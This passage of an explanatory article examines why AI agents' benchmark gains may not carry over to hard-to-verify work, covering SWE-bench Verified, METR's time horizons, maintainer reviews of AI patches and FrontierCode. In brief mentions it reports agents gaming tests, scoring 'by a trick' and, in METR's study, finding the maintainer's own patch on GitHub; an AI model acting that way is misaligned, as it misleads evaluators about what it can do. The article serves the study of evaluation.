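# Why AI benchmark gains may not carry over to real work that is hard to evaluate

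## What does a benchmark score measure, and what makes work hard to verify?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments use them to judge what the model can do. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents' scores have risen quickly, but agents may not have improved as much at the work people want to give them. Most benchmarks consist of tasks whose results a program can check, while a good deal of paid work produces a plan or advice that can't be checked this way.

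According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review says the central question about recent AI progress is how far gains on automatically checkable tasks carry over to work where success is harder to measure.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task starts from a real bug report, or "issue", about one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The people who run the project had already fixed the bug, and their fix came with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result against the expected one.

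One task involves SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that its kernS function crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The agent receives the report's text and a copy of SymPy's code, but never sees the tests. It has to find the cause of the crash and write a patch, which is an edit to the code.

A program then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The first set contains tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. For this task, they include a check that kernS returns the right expression for the input in the report. The second set contains tests that passed both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the agent's patch has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

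A grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. SWE-bench Verified has an automatic grader, a program that scores an output without judgment, by running tests or comparing the output with a stored answer.

The score is the share of tasks solved. When OpenAI released the benchmark, its GPT-4o model solved 166 of the 500 tasks, or 33.2%. Such a score measures the model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier set, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

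The 500 tasks are a filtered selection from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the older tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: a description too vague to act on, and tests that would reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Most of the 500 tasks are still small. The developers estimated that 196 of the fixes would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

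### From the score to the work

Suppose an agent scores 80% on such a benchmark, and a manager concludes that it can do most of the company's bug fixing. The manager is relying on four assumptions:

- The grader is right about which outputs are good.
- The tasks resemble the company's work.
- The score reflects skill, and not earlier exposure to the answers.
- An agent that succeeded in the test will succeed again in use.

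Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. For example, a benchmark with perfect tests and fresh tasks is still a poor guide to a job made up of different tasks.

A grader can reject good work. In another SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn pointed out that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test passed only if the new code raised a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve. A grader can also make the opposite error, false acceptance, by passing work that is not good enough. OpenAI asked its screeners to report this too, for example where an agent could easily game the tests.

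These errors can be large, and they can lower scores as well as raise them. The original SWE-bench made coding agents look worse than they were. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on that version to 33.2% on the screened one. Some of that rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but success rates also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had mainly removed impossible tasks.

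In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its test tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work. The tasks are self-contained and come with instructions that define success. Most jobs involve working with other people and drawing on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than with two hours of an experienced employee's work.

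Exposure to the answers goes by the name of contamination: benchmark tasks or answers sit in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably met SWE-bench tasks already, since the tasks come from public GitHub pages and developers train large models on text from the internet. (In February 2026 the company said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value.)

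An average score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently on the same task. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. The overall success rate was near one half. A user who knew which tasks fell into each group could work with such an agent quite comfortably, but the average doesn't identify them. OpenAI's first figures for SWE-bench Verified came from a single run with each scaffold, and a single run cannot separate the three groups.

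### The time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent got the score by a trick. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. It can take this form:

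p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a β of about 0.8, which means GPT-5 would complete about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 36% of tasks twice as long. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of around half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short,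 and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long list of small jobs also doesn't count as a long task, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's fourth-quarter update, gives the latest estimates, dated 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The blog emptysqua.re gives METR's figures for two older models as two seconds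 for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025).

The exact horizon lengths are less reliable than the general direction. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and had estimated the rest. When METR changed the set of tasks and the software that runs them, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. The uncertainty was far greater for the longest horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much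 longer tasks, but Faisal notes that their human times are also mostly estimates.

Analysts who have tried to correct for noisy human times disagree even on the direction of the error. METR (2026) suggested in March that a correction might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% after also accounting for people who tried a task and failed. If human times were systematically off by as much as individual testers differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

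The doubling time was much more stable in ErnestScribbler's analysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This suggests that noise in the human times has little effect on it. The choice of tasks had a larger effect when METR changed its task set in January, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, and the public data cannot show whether it did.

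Contamination may also be a problem here, since about 15% of METR's tasks are public. In its March analysis, METR found that excluding these tasks made little difference to most models' 50% horizons. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. METR traced the fall to high scores on one public group of tasks and thought those scores looked legitimate, so the fall does not show that the model had seen the answers. Excluding the public tasks also lowered the 80% horizons of most recent models somewhat.

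A doubling of an AI's time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

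The chart still covers the same kind of task after these corrections. METR chose the tasks in its main suite partly because they have clear success criteria that a program can evaluate.

### What makes a task hard to verify

A task is hard to verify if checking its result is slow or expensive, or if competent people would disagree about the result. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. He is mainly interested in training, which he thinks works best on tasks with all five properties, but the list is just as useful for thinking about measurement.

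1. Objective truth. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Nobody disputes that kernS should return an expression and not crash.
2. Speed. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time, as when a company runs the same tests on hundreds of computers.
4. Low noise. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely. The scikit-learn test falls down here, because it would reject perfectly good fixes.
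5. Graded reward. It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse. Tests with only a pass or a fail do not allow this, but Wei points out that an average over many tasks does give a graded number. The percentage on SWE-bench Verified is an average of this sort.

A finished sudoku is very easy to check. Each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once, and a program can confirm that almost instantly.

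Wei observes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that it would be hard for a benchmark without them to become popular. If so, benchmark tasks are a skewed sample of work, because they were chosen partly for being easy to check.

Work can lack these properties for different reasons. Some results can be checked, but only with a lot of effort. Specialists who read a long mathematical proof carefully will usually agree in the end on whether it is valid, but reading it may take them months. Preparation can reduce this effort. Wei's examples are an answer key, which lets anyone mark a competition problem at once, and a thorough set of tests, which saves a reviewer from reading the code line by line. Similarly, once someone has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step, and a person only has to confirm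 that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.

Other results take a long time to verify. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Extra reviewers would not help much, since the evidence does not exist yet.

Competent reviewers may disagree about what makes a strategy memo good. If a memo advises a firm on whether to enter a new market, one experienced director may want a clear recommendation, while another may want the risks set out and the decision left to the board. They may mark the same memo very differently. A larger panel gives a steadier average, but the average still depends on who sits on the panel.

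The goal may also be unclear from the start because the person asking for the work has not decided what they want. This happens in programming too. The user who reported the scikit-learn problem asked whether they had missed something, so an agent first had to guess whether the behaviour was a bug or a deliberate choice. OpenAI's screeners flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they examined as underspecified. To fix a task like that, someone would have to ask the user what they meant, because a better grader would not make the goal clearer.

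A single piece of work can have all of these problems. Checking the figures in the strategy memo might take an analyst a day. It may take years to learn whether the advice was sound, and even then the directors may disagree about how much of the outcome to credit to the memo. But a program can check that the memo's columns of figures add up. Most work mixes parts that are easy to verify with parts that are not.

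Whether checking work is easier than doing it depends on the task, as Wei's examples show. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking the solution. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

One of Wei's examples of easy checking is doubtful. He says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, though building one takes a team of engineers years. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. One example is enough to show that software has a flaw, but a reviewer can show that it has none only by considering every way it might fail.

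One reply is that reviewers can send back work they cannot check and ask for a simpler version or for evidence that is easier to follow. This works well for a proof, because its author can add the missing steps, but less well for the diet, because explanation cannot replace the years of observation.

When an automatic grader won't work, evaluators can use holistic review, in which a person judges whether the whole output is good enough to use. They can also use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. A person or a model judge (a language model used as a grader) marks the output against it. A rubric for the strategy memo might give two points for naming the main competitors and five for a costed recommendation. Rubrics make marking faster and more consistent, but they cover only what their writers thought to list, so a memo could collect every point and still recommend the wrong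 market. Holistic review isn't limited to a list, but it takes more of an expert's time. In one of the new tasks in METR's November update, AI models had to design evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations on whether METR could use them in its work.

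## Would people accept the work that passes automatic tests?

Researchers can measure how much a test-based score overstates an agent's work by grading the same output twice, once with tests and once by holistic review. Software suits such a study because both kinds of grading already exist there. A programmer proposes a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, which contains a patch and a description of it. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, then merge the patch into the project or ask for changes.

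### A first comparison on 18 issues

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two kinds of grading on 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The issues came from METR's trial of developer speed, where they had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the maintainer's tests. METR instructed it to test its solution and run the project's formatting checks. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the maintainer's own patch on GitHub.

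The agent passed all of the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues (they had no time for the other three) and judged that none of the patches was ready to merge without substantial further work.

Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so this result is not as bad as it sounds. The other 11 would have failed on an ordinary benchmark too. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patch about one time in 16.

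The kinds of failure are more informative than the zero. METR's reviewers looked for five of them, and each patch could have several.

| Type of failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts of the change lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
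| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Failures outside core functionality were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that didn't. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to the other things maintainers care about, at least in this small sample. One of the four passing patches also had a fault in its core functionality, which the tests were meant to catch.

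One of the stdlib-js issues asked for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting any of its characters. This is difficult because a computer may store what a reader sees as one character, such as a family emoji, as several joined together. The maintainer's 26 tests included emoji with different skin tones and positions counted from the end of the text. The agent's function passed them all, and METR's reviewers considered it functionally identical to the maintainer's. But it was longer, didn't use a counting function that the library already had, and unnecessarily checked the types of its inputs. The patch also fell short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person could fix all of this in 15 minutes.

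METR's staff estimated that the four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had needed per issue. A patch that nobody would merge as it stands can therefore still save time. The size of the saving is very uncertain. The staff based their estimates on a comparison of the agent's patches with the maintainers' patches, and did not ask the maintainers. The 1.3 hours is also an average over all the issues, and the four with passing patches may have been shorter jobs.

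Both projects are large and have hundreds of contributors, so they hold patches to high standards. A script that one analyst runs once a month may need no documentation, and an agent's first attempt at it could be acceptable. METR also used a basic scaffold and thought that a more elaborate one, or prompts written for each project, might close some of the gap.

### Blind review by maintainers

METR's second study, published in March 2026, used real maintainers and many more patches. The four maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

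The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged at the time. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This was meant to stop reviewers from being harder on a patch because an AI wrote it, though a maintainer might still remember a patch from their own project or recognise an AI's style.

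METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. First, METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This probably helped the agents, since all four passing patches in the August study had lacked adequate tests. Second, the maintainers couldn't use continuous integration, the tools that run tests and style checks on every new patch, because these no longer worked on the old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests.

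The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had once merged every one of them. Most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable: on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a patch they would merge. METR took the 68% as its baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

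If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no such correction, because all of the human patches pass the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. This could be unfair to the agents, since tests sometimes reject good work, so METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found a valid fix for only one of the issues.

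On average, the test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample) of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. For a model that scores 60% on the tests, these average gaps would mean an adjusted rate of about 36% and a raw rate of about 25%. A company that sent the model's patches to reviewers like these should expect an acceptance rate near the raw one. The adjusted rate better measures how far the model falls short of the people who wrote the original fixes.

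METR's margins of error do not include uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 human patches, sampling error alone could put the true baseline between about 55% and 81%. If any maintainers recognised patches that their project had merged, the baseline is probably too high, which would make the gap look larger than it is. But even with a baseline of 55%, the adjusted rate for the model in the example would rise only to about 45%, still 15 points below its test score.

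The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the data don't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the maintainer's.

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. The third reason was code quality, which covers code that is too long or ignores the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so its test score rose while its acceptance rate hardly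 changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

Minor flaws in otherwise good patches cannot explain most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' decisions. METR also tried a softer criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to one they would merge. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, but the models' scores on it were still only about half of their test scores.

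METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5's horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. The exact values are uncertain, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data. METR was confident only that the horizons were much longer when based on the tests.

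The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. METR therefore did not claim that the study was a fair comparison between AI and people, or that the agents were incapable of passing review. It thought better prompts and more feedback could probably solve many of the code quality problems. The study also covers only part of one benchmark and uses only one scaffold.

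### Is acceptance rising more slowly than test scores?

METR found some evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. The test score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. A growing gap would mean that benchmarks overstate progress as well as current ability, and it would be harder to correct for than a constant gap, which readers could subtract.

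The standard error of that figure is 5.5 points, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on which data are included. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Acceptance rose over 20 points a year more slowly than test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but 12 points a year faster in scikit-learn. METR called the result weak evidence.

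The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better* drew the stronger conclusion from METR's merge rates that models had not become better at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted the rates slightly better than a gentle upward slope. But METR's data contain only five models, too few to reliably distinguish slow improvement from none. METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows improvement that a merge rate misses, such as patches from Claude Opus 4 that now failed only on code quality.

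A difference in points per year can also be misleading. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If a model's test score rises from 40% to 60%, its acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, even though a passing patch is as likely to be acceptable as before. The acceptance rate would therefore be expected to rise by fewer points per year than the test score even if code quality kept pace with test performance.

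### FrontierCode and the models of 2026

The best coding models of late 2026 are much newer than any in METR's study, and nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with them. The closest substitutes are benchmarks designed to grade code as a maintainer would. One is FrontierCode, made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings among the reasons for building it.

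Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks for the first version, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and divided them into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, while a non-blocker covers a lesser point such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

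The grader combines several kinds of check:

- It runs hidden tests on the patch. For complex tasks a language model can first adapt the tests, so that a good solution does not fail because it gave a function a different name.
- It runs the project's own build and style checks.
- It runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes on the unfixed code could not have detected the problem.
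- It checks whether the patch changes only the files it needs to and stays within a size limit.
- A model judge reads the patch and marks it for qualities such as adherence to the project's conventions.

One task in the first version asked for a single function to print all warnings in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would still pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning will end up there. Under the criteria, this is a blocker, so the patch gets zero. Another maintainer might well have merged it and asked for a tidier version later.

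Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method and raises the standard. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks have 43% more blockers and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. The requests are deliberately left incomplete. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and the agent is expected to fix both.

Every model that Cognition listed scored lower on the new version, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised the 50.0% score as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's. Cognition has a conflict of interest in ranking its own model on its own benchmark, but the new version lowered SWE-2's score by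 far more than Claude Opus 5.5's.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports from Anthropic's launch material that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 in November. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2's average cost rose to $44.70 a task, but it scored lower than at the next setting down.

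The share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1%, because that figure is an average score in which a patch that fails a blocker gets zero and one that clears them all gets at most 100%. The score and the share can be very close. The website Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's documentation, reports a score of 29.3% and a pass rate of 30.2% for Claude Fable 5 on the hardest tasks of the first version.

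FrontierCode's 49.1% is close to METR's "roughly half" only by coincidence. METR's figure is a share of patches that had already passed the tests, while FrontierCode's score is an average over all attempts. FrontierCode 2.0 also sets much larger tasks than those in METR's sample, where the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. FrontierCode has no human baseline like METR's 68%, and no maintainer reads the patches that Fable 5.2 submits. FrontierCode's agents also receive the project's guidelines on testing and style and have to write tests, whereas METR's maintainers ignored tests in their reviews.

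Comparisons between models on the same version of FrontierCode are safer. On the 50 hardest tasks of the first version, Lu and colleagues reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% the same month. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the scaffold can differ between models. That may account for part of the difference in scores. Still, a doubling of the score fits METR's view that the agents of 2025 had not reached a fixed limit. It does not show that the gap between passing tests and being accepted has closed, because FrontierCode publishes no tests-only score for the same patches.

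Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, does give two scores, a "basic" and a "tasteful" solve rate. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. For the tasteful rate, a model also judges qualities such as how well the patch fits the existing code. Claude Fable 5.1 had a basic rate of 57.9% and a tasteful rate of 34.7%, so about 40% of its working solutions fell short on quality. The 23-point gap is close to METR's 24, and Claude Fable 5.1 is about a year newer than any model whose work METR's maintainers reviewed. But the similarity may be a coincidence, because the judge is a model and there is no human baseline.

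Some of what reviewers ask for can be tested automatically once somebody has written it down. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility, into tests that run separately from the functional tests. Many AI patches passed the functional tests but failed these. At least part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers therefore comes from incomplete tests rather than differences in taste.

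### How good a guide is a merge decision?

All of these studies take a maintainer's approval as the standard, but maintainers make mistakes and disagree with each other. The rejected human patches in METR's study are one sign of this. Another is that in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged. Cognition says its audits frequently found subtle faults in the merged patches. In one case an agent found a security vulnerability in the project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

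Merge records from everyday projects are even harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, 717 of them by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and another 33.1% came with no visible reason. A maintainer may close a request for reasons unrelated to the patch's quality, such as someone else having already fixed the problem. Among the merged requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits, but a raw merge rate still counts them as successes. METR's experiment avoids much of this confusion because its maintainers reviewed every patch under the same conditions and gave a reason for each rejection.

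Reviewers also seldom check everything that a patch is supposed to achieve. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of patches meant to make software run faster, reviewers gave no reason for 61% of rejections and asked for a speed measurement in only 3%. The study reran a small number of the rejected patches and found the promised improvement in a quarter of them. The improvement did not appear in more than half, although most of these failures were on test workloads that an AI agent had made up. Some of the rejected patches would therefore have made the software faster, but the maintainers could have found that out only by timing them.

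## Do benchmark tasks resemble the work agents are given?

Careful review improves the grading of a patch, but it doesn't change which tasks the agent attempted. As Wei pointed out, benchmark builders favour work that is easy to check. They therefore tend to leave out work with a vague goal or a result that is hard to judge.

### How the mix of tasks changes a score

Here, a task is "clear" if its instructions define success and a grader can easily check the result, and "unclear" otherwise. For example, fixing a crash that a test reproduces is a clear task, but deciding which of a program's bugs to fix first is an unclear one because competent engineers would disagree about the order.

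Suppose an agent completes 80% of clear tasks and 40% of unclear ones. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are clear, the agent's score is:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

In a job where only half of the tasks are clear, the same agent completes:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The whole 16-point difference comes from the mix of tasks.

A benchmark with too many clear tasks can also exaggerate progress, but only if agents improve faster on clear tasks than on unclear ones. If a new model completes 90% of clear tasks and still only 40% of unclear ones, the benchmark score rises by nine points, but the success rate in the job rises by only five. If the model instead improves by ten points on both kinds of task, both rise by ten.

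A benchmark could publish separate success rates for clear and unclear tasks, and each employer could then weight them to match its own work. But a benchmark with only ten unclear tasks can't measure success on them precisely. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

### Clear and unclear tasks of the same length

Some critics of the time horizon argue that too few of the tasks in METR's suite are unclear at any given length. A two-hour task with a full set of tests counts the same as a two-hour task with a vague goal, though the vague one may be much harder for an agent. If most of the suite's two-hour tasks are clear, the measured success rate at two hours is higher than the rate for ordinary two-hour work. The error may grow with task length, since long projects tend to involve more decisions about what to do and when the result is good enough.

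The critics propose testing whether length alone predicts success. Researchers could have a language model rate how unclear each task is, then check whether the ratings improve predictions among tasks of the same length. If they do, evaluators need to match real work on clarity as well as length. Otherwise, it hardly matters which two-hour tasks a suite contains. But the test needs a good number of unclear tasks, which the critics think METR's suite lacks, so finding no effect in the current suite would be weak evidence that clarity doesn't matter.

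Other measures of difficulty also have problems. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's fee was only loosely related to its difficulty. The critics suggest recording several properties of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to complete it.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real paid work, and agents can do them without a graphical interface. One of its researchers has guessed that time horizons on most other software tasks are within a factor of about ten of METR's figures. If horizons on those tasks are shorter by a constant factor, agents will reach any given task length later, but the doubling time will be the same. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. The delay would be longer if the gap is widening.

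Longer tasks may also indirectly test some unclear work. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to decide what to try first and when to give up, even if a program can check the final result.

### Which jobs do benchmarks cover?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match each one to fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed on about 90% of the matches.

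Most of the benchmark tasks are computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. That category accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. This comparison somewhat overstates the mismatch, because many other jobs involve physical work that no software agent could do, but the benchmarks also underrepresent digital office work. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%. The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers, and hardly test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

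Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming to benchmark developers favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. This fits the selection effect, but the study did not measure how verifiable each task was. Benchmark developers may also choose programming because they know it best. Programming skill can be useful in other fields too, because an agent can write software to analyse a company's accounts or process a hospital's records. Only a small share of benchmark tasks are legal, so benchmarks provide little direct evidence of how well or badly agents do legal work.

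A benchmark in the right field may still cover only part of a job. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,464 task descriptions from O\*NET into 18 work activities, such as analysis, inspection, advising and coordination. They then examined one task from each of three benchmarks to see what success on it would show.

- **GDPval.** The task asks for a tool to assess the risk posed by applicants for US federal grants. An expert compares the result with a professional's version. A good result shows that the agent can produce a specified compliance document, but nobody goes on to use the tool in a grant review.
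- **OfficeQA Pro.** The agent has to find national defence spending for 1940 and 1953 in old Treasury bulletins and correct it for inflation. A program checks the final number. An analyst would normally also leave a record of sources and formulas for a colleague to check, but the benchmark does not score one.
- **APEX-SWE.** The agent writes a script that uploads a file to a simulated cloud storage service, and tests check that the file arrives. The task does not cover who should have access to the file, or how to undo the change if something goes wrong.

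Hua and colleagues show what these scores leave unmeasured, but they don't show that agents would fail at it. An agent that builds a good risk assessment tool might also be good at using it. To find out, someone would have to test the agent in a grant office. Hua and colleagues accept that such studies are expensive, often private and hard to compare.

### Benchmarks built from professional and everyday work

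Five recent benchmarks are designed to more closely resemble the work people are paid for or do every day. Two of them rely on human graders.

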